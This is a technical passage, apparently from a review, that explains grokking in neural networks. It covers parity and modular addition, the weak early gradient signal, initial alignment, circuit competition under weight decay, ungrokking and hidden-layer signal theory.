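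Modular addition is similar, since parity of two bits is addition modulo 2 and, for any modulus, knowing only one of the two numbers gives no information about their sum. The features are now waves instead of single bits, and the product of a wave in a and a wave in b is uncorrelated with every function of the sum unless their frequencies match. For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, so only 56 of the 3,136 possible pairs match.

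### A gradient with three useful entries

Barak and colleagues solve a simplified network that shows how small the useful part of the gradient is. It splits the inputs into k equal groups, each with one relevant bit, and multiplies together a weighted sum from each group. Take k = 3, start every weight at 1 and let the loss be −y·f(x), where y is the right answer and f(x) the output. Averaged over all possible inputs, the gradient is zero on every weight except the three on the relevant bits. Those three grow according to

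$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^2, \qquad v(t) = \frac{1}{1-t}.$$

With 1,000 inputs per group, accuracy reaches 51% at about t = 0.91 and 99% at about t = 0.99. During the first nine tenths of training, the relevant weights grow from 1 to about 11 but remain small compared with the combined effect of the other 999 weights in each group. The average loss, −v³, falls throughout, so there is no barrier. Barak and colleagues prove that for k of at least 3, the share of training time spent with an error above 49% approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

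Training averages the gradient over m examples instead of all possible inputs. Each gradient entry therefore contains random noise of size about $(n/3)/\sqrt m$, compared with a signal of 1 on the three relevant weights. The following table shows how many examples make the noise as small as the signal, and the approximate cosine, for 100 examples, between the first downhill step and the direction in which only the relevant weights grow.

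| Inputs | Examples needed for noise to equal signal | Cosine with 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 | 0.78 |
| 21 | 49 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 39 | 169 | 0.21 |

If every step uses new examples, the gradient noise averages out and the signal accumulates, but if training reuses the same examples, the noise keeps pushing the weights in much the same direction. Moving in that direction lowers the training loss, so the network memorises. This plausibly explains why networks grok on small parity datasets.

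In ordinary networks, the irrelevant weights also have nonzero gradients, so the signal is that gradients are larger on the relevant weights. For a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, the gradient on each relevant weight depends on how well a majority vote over all the bits correlates with a product of k − 1 bits. For each irrelevant weight, the product has k + 1 bits and the correlation is weaker. With k = 4 and 13 inputs, the gradient sizes are about 0.010 and 0.003. With 41 inputs, they are about 0.0016 and 0.0001. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. It shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, where n is the number of inputs, so detecting it takes on the order of $n^{k-1}$ examples.

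They prove that a two-layer ReLU network can learn parity through this signal, and that the relevant bits stand out after a single step if the batch is large enough. The proof requires an even k, special starting weights and a batch of about $n^k$ examples. In their experiments, training also worked with ordinary starting weights and with batches as small as one example.

### How training time grows, and whether it is a search

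Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on inputs of up to n = 30 bits, of which k = 2 to 4 were relevant. Most of their experiments used fresh examples at every step. On these small tasks, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, and the power was proportional to k. On larger tasks the power rose, so the polynomial law held only over a limited range.

Several results contradict the idea that training finds the right bits by random search, even though the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first attempt than on any later one, but none of a million training runs succeeded near the start. Runs with the same starting weights but different batches took similar amounts of time. Widening the network had diminishing returns, whereas a random search would keep getting faster as more neurons searched in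 parallel. The largest change in any single weight also grew steadily while the error was flat, which the paper calls hidden progress.

A network that sees only new examples can't memorise them, so its training accuracy also stays low during the plateau in these runs, and the plateau isn't grokking. But when Barak and colleagues used small fixed training sets with weight decay, the networks first fitted the training data and generalised much later. The early gradient can therefore slow generalisation in both settings, but it produces a grokking gap only when the network can also memorise.

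### Initial alignment

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, ask how closely a network has to match its target before training begins. They define the initial alignment as

$$\text{INAL}(f) = \max_v\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\!\left[\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x)\,N_v(x;\theta_0)\big]\Big)^2\right],$$

where f is the target and $N_v$ is the output of neuron v. To estimate it, take one neuron, correlate its output with the right answers, square the result and average over random starting weights. The alignment is the value for the best neuron. This needs labelled examples but no trained network, which is an advantage over the cosine.

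The theorem concerns targets on n bits whose alignment shrinks faster than every power of 1/n. Irrelevant inputs, which hide the relevant ones, are added to bring the total to $n^{1+\epsilon}$, for any fixed ε above zero. A fully connected network of polynomial size, trained by noisy gradient descent, then can't do noticeably better than chance within a polynomial number of steps.

The argument uses the symmetry of the starting weights, which don't distinguish one input from another. If training can learn the target, it must be equally able to learn the target with its inputs in any other order. A very low alignment implies that the target depends almost entirely on products of many bits. After the padding, two reordered versions rarely depend on the same bits, so they are almost uncorrelated. The gradients for all the versions are then nearly the same, and the noise hides the small remaining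 difference.

The theorem applies to rules that involve more and more bits as the input grows, so it doesn't rule out learning three-bit parity. For a parity of a fixed number of bits $k$, the alignment shrinks only polynomially with the number of input bits $n$. It is generally of order $n^{-k}$, and Abbe and colleagues prove that it is at least of order $n^{-(k+1)}$. For three-bit parity, going from 13 input bits to 40 would reduce the alignment by a factor of about 29 under the first rate and 90 under the second.

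In one experiment with 100 inputs, the alignment for three-bit parity was about a twentieth of that for a majority vote. A network trained on three-bit parity for 100 epochs generalised poorly. Gradient descent can learn three-bit parity given enough steps, so the network may have failed only because training was too short.

Initial alignment also doesn't depend on which examples are in the training set, because it averages over all inputs. It therefore can't explain why Tian and colleagues' transformer grokked on a random half of the addition table but not on a symmetric half.

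### Polynomial or exponential growth under concealment

Concealment gives a network more ways to memorise and also weakens the early gradient. These two effects suggest different growth rates for training time. When the input grows from 13 bits to 40, the number of parity rules of any size grows by a factor of $2^{27}$, or about 134 million, but the number of three-bit rules grows by a factor of only 35. If the early gradient determines the delay and the number of bits in the rule, k, is fixed, we would expect training time to grow roughly as a power of the number of inputs.

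Miller and colleagues instead fitted an exponential to the grokking gap, but they used modular tasks and added either no dimensions or only 10 to 40. That range may be too narrow to distinguish the two kinds of growth. Their tasks encode each number modulo 7 with seven inputs, so l added dimensions give 14 + l inputs. If a curve proportional to the cube of 14 + l and an exponential agree at l = 0 and l = 40, they differ at l = 20 by a factor of about two, which noise between runs could hide. At l = 80 the exponential is about 11 times higher.

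An exponential delay is still possible. The power law for parity comes from training on fresh examples, whereas the concealment runs reused a fixed training set. Adding dimensions makes that set less adequate, and the delay can grow very steeply as data becomes scarcer. The best test would train on three-bit parity with a fixed training set and many more added dimensions, and report $E_1$ and $E_2$ separately.

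### What grows during the plateau

Hidden progress also occurs in modular addition. Nanda and colleagues worked out how their trained transformer adds. It represents each number by its position on a circle, at several frequencies k, and adds the two angles using trigonometric identities. It then gives every possible answer c a score close to

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

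The right answer makes every cosine equal to 1. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With frequency 14 alone, an answer off by 8 would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores 1.4.

Because the team knew the mechanism, they could measure it during training. They calculated the restricted loss by keeping only the five frequencies in the network's outputs, so it falls as the general circuit improves. They calculated the excluded loss on the training data after removing those frequencies, so it rises as the network relies less on memorisation and more on the general circuit.

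| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The general circuit was therefore already in place when test loss dropped. During cleanup, the memorising parts disappeared, so they no longer interfered with it on new inputs. This is strong evidence that the delay was not just the time taken for a chance jump to the general solution. But the measures can't predict the delay, because calculating them requires knowing which frequencies the trained network uses. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the transition will come.

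In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) found a similar competition in networks trained on parity. A dense subnetwork fits the training data first, while a sparse one produces the outputs that generalise and grows as the network groks. The early gradient may explain this order, because a dense subnetwork can use chance correlations between the labels and all the inputs, while a sparse one that computes the true rule depends on the weak signal from a few relevant bits.

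### A general circuit that is efficient but slow

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute grokking to competition between circuits under weight decay. They call a circuit efficient if it needs only a small weight norm to produce large output scores. In their account, grokking requires a general circuit and a memorising circuit that both fit the training data, and the general circuit must be more efficient but slower to learn. The memorising circuit grows first, and weight decay then favours the general one.

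Varma and colleagues built a simulation with these ingredients. Two fixed lookup tables stand in for the circuits, and training adjusts only their strengths, $w_G$ for the general table and $w_M$ for the memorising one. Both tables give the right answer on training examples, but on test examples the memorising table gives a confident wrong answer. The test prediction therefore becomes correct only when $w_G$ exceeds $w_M$, however long $w_G$ has been growing. Test loss never fell when they made the general table less efficient, and generalisation was not delayed when they let both tables learn at the same speed.

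The simulation can't explain the slowness, because they put it in by hand. Each strength is a product of two smaller weights, one of which starts at zero. The general table is slow because its other weight starts at a low value b. If the gradient signal had a constant strength s, the time for $w_G$ to reach 1 would be

$$t = \frac{1}{2s}\,\text{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{2}{b^2}\right).$$

Reducing the starting value b from 1 to 0.01 makes learning about seven times slower, while making the signal a hundred times weaker makes learning a hundred times slower. The simulation uses a low starting value, and parity has a weak signal. Varma and colleagues list the cause of slow learning in real networks as an open question.

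Their experiments mainly test efficiency. A general circuit already gives the right answer on any new training example, so its efficiency shouldn't depend on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it should become less efficient as the set grows. They confirmed both predictions on addition modulo 113, although results varied considerably between seeds. They obtained purely memorising networks by training on random labels, so those networks had memorised a different task.

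If one efficiency falls with more data and the other stays the same, the two should be equal at some critical dataset size. Below it, weight decay should favour memorisation even in a network that has already generalised. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table, then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to near zero, a drop they call ungrokking. The threshold was sharp and almost the same at every weight decay they tried.

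Ungrokking removes the problem of reaching the general solution, because the network starts there. Its training accuracy is already perfect, but further training still moves it away from that solution. So accessibility from random weights can't be the only thing that determines where training ends.

Nanda and colleagues' networks with p = 53 don't fit so easily, because they generalised at a weight decay of 5 but not at 1. If the critical size doesn't depend on weight decay, they should have generalised at 1 too, unless their training was too short.

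Near the critical dataset size, both circuits might survive and produce middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least 6 of the 200 networks clearly ended in this state, and one of the runs they show reached 83% test accuracy. This outcome is consistent with the theory but doesn't strictly follow from it. Other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. The team guesses that many of the semi-grokked runs would eventually have done the same, which makes semi-grokking weaker evidence than ungrokking.

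### When the hidden layer receives a useful signal

A theory that Yuandong Tian published in 2025, in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, explains why the signal for general features might arrive late. He is not the Tian of the experiment with symmetric splits. Cullen and colleagues summarise the theory for a two-layer network with hidden outputs F, output weights V, right answers Y and squared error. Leaving out a step that centres the data, the downhill signal to the hidden layer is

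$$G = (Y - FV)\,V^{T}.$$

In the early stage, this signal is mostly noise. The output weights are random at first, so they send each hidden unit an arbitrary mixture of the errors on different answers. The output layer then quickly fits the training data using features that have barely changed, which is called lazy training. In the later stage, V reflects the task, so G does too, gaining a component that moves the hidden units together towards useful features.

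By then, however, the error Y − FV is small. Suppose that the output layer has settled under a weight decay of η. In a direction where the hidden outputs have a squared size of s, the share of the answer that remains unfitted is

$$\frac{\eta}{s+\eta}.$$

For s = 10 and η = 0.01, that is 0.1%. The hidden layer finally receives a meaningful but very weak signal. When η is small, halving it roughly halves the signal and should double the time it takes to learn the features.

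Drift towards smaller weights would also make the delay inversely proportional to weight decay. The good fit Truong and colleagues found for this relation is therefore compatible with two roles for weight decay. It could move the network by shrinking its weights, or it could preserve a small training error from which the hidden layer can keep learning. Freezing the output layer after memorisation and varying only the remaining training error would help to distinguish these roles.

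The calculation assumes squared error and an output layer that has finished learning. Without weight decay, the remaining error would go to zero whenever the early features can fit the data. Kumar and colleagues' networks grokked without weight decay, so their hidden layers presumably learned from the error before the output layer removed it.

### A rival explanation or a detailed case

If an accessible region is one that training reaches quickly from typical starting weights, then slow learning of a circuit is a specific example of low accessibility. Varma and colleagues' simulation has the same structure as the hypothesis of Miller and colleagues. The memorising table gives low error at a high norm. The general table does so at a lower norm, and weight decay shifts strength to it from the memorising table.

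Shifting strength from the memorising table to the general one can raise the total norm before lowering it. In the simulation, a table with strength w has a norm of $w^{1/\kappa}P$, where κ plays the role of the number of layers and P is the norm at full strength. Suppose κ = 3, the general table has P = 1, the memorising one has P = 2, and the two strengths always add up to 1. The total squared norm starts at 4, rises to about 4.02 when the general table has 1.5% of the strength, and then falls until the general table has nearly all of it. The general table therefore needs a little strength before weight decay favours it, and the early gradient can provide that.

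Slow learning competes with other versions of the accessibility hypothesis. If the general circuit grows steadily during the plateau, the delay doesn't come from general solutions being rare or from a long wait for noise to carry the network over a barrier. The idea that the two kinds of solution lie in separate regions also fits less well, because the memorizing and general circuits exist in the same network and gradually change in strength.

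The circuit explanation, like the original one, is circular unless there is evidence of slowness besides the delay itself. For parity, researchers can estimate the early signal from n and k before training begins. For modular addition, they still need a way to estimate the circuit's growth rate without having seen the finished network.
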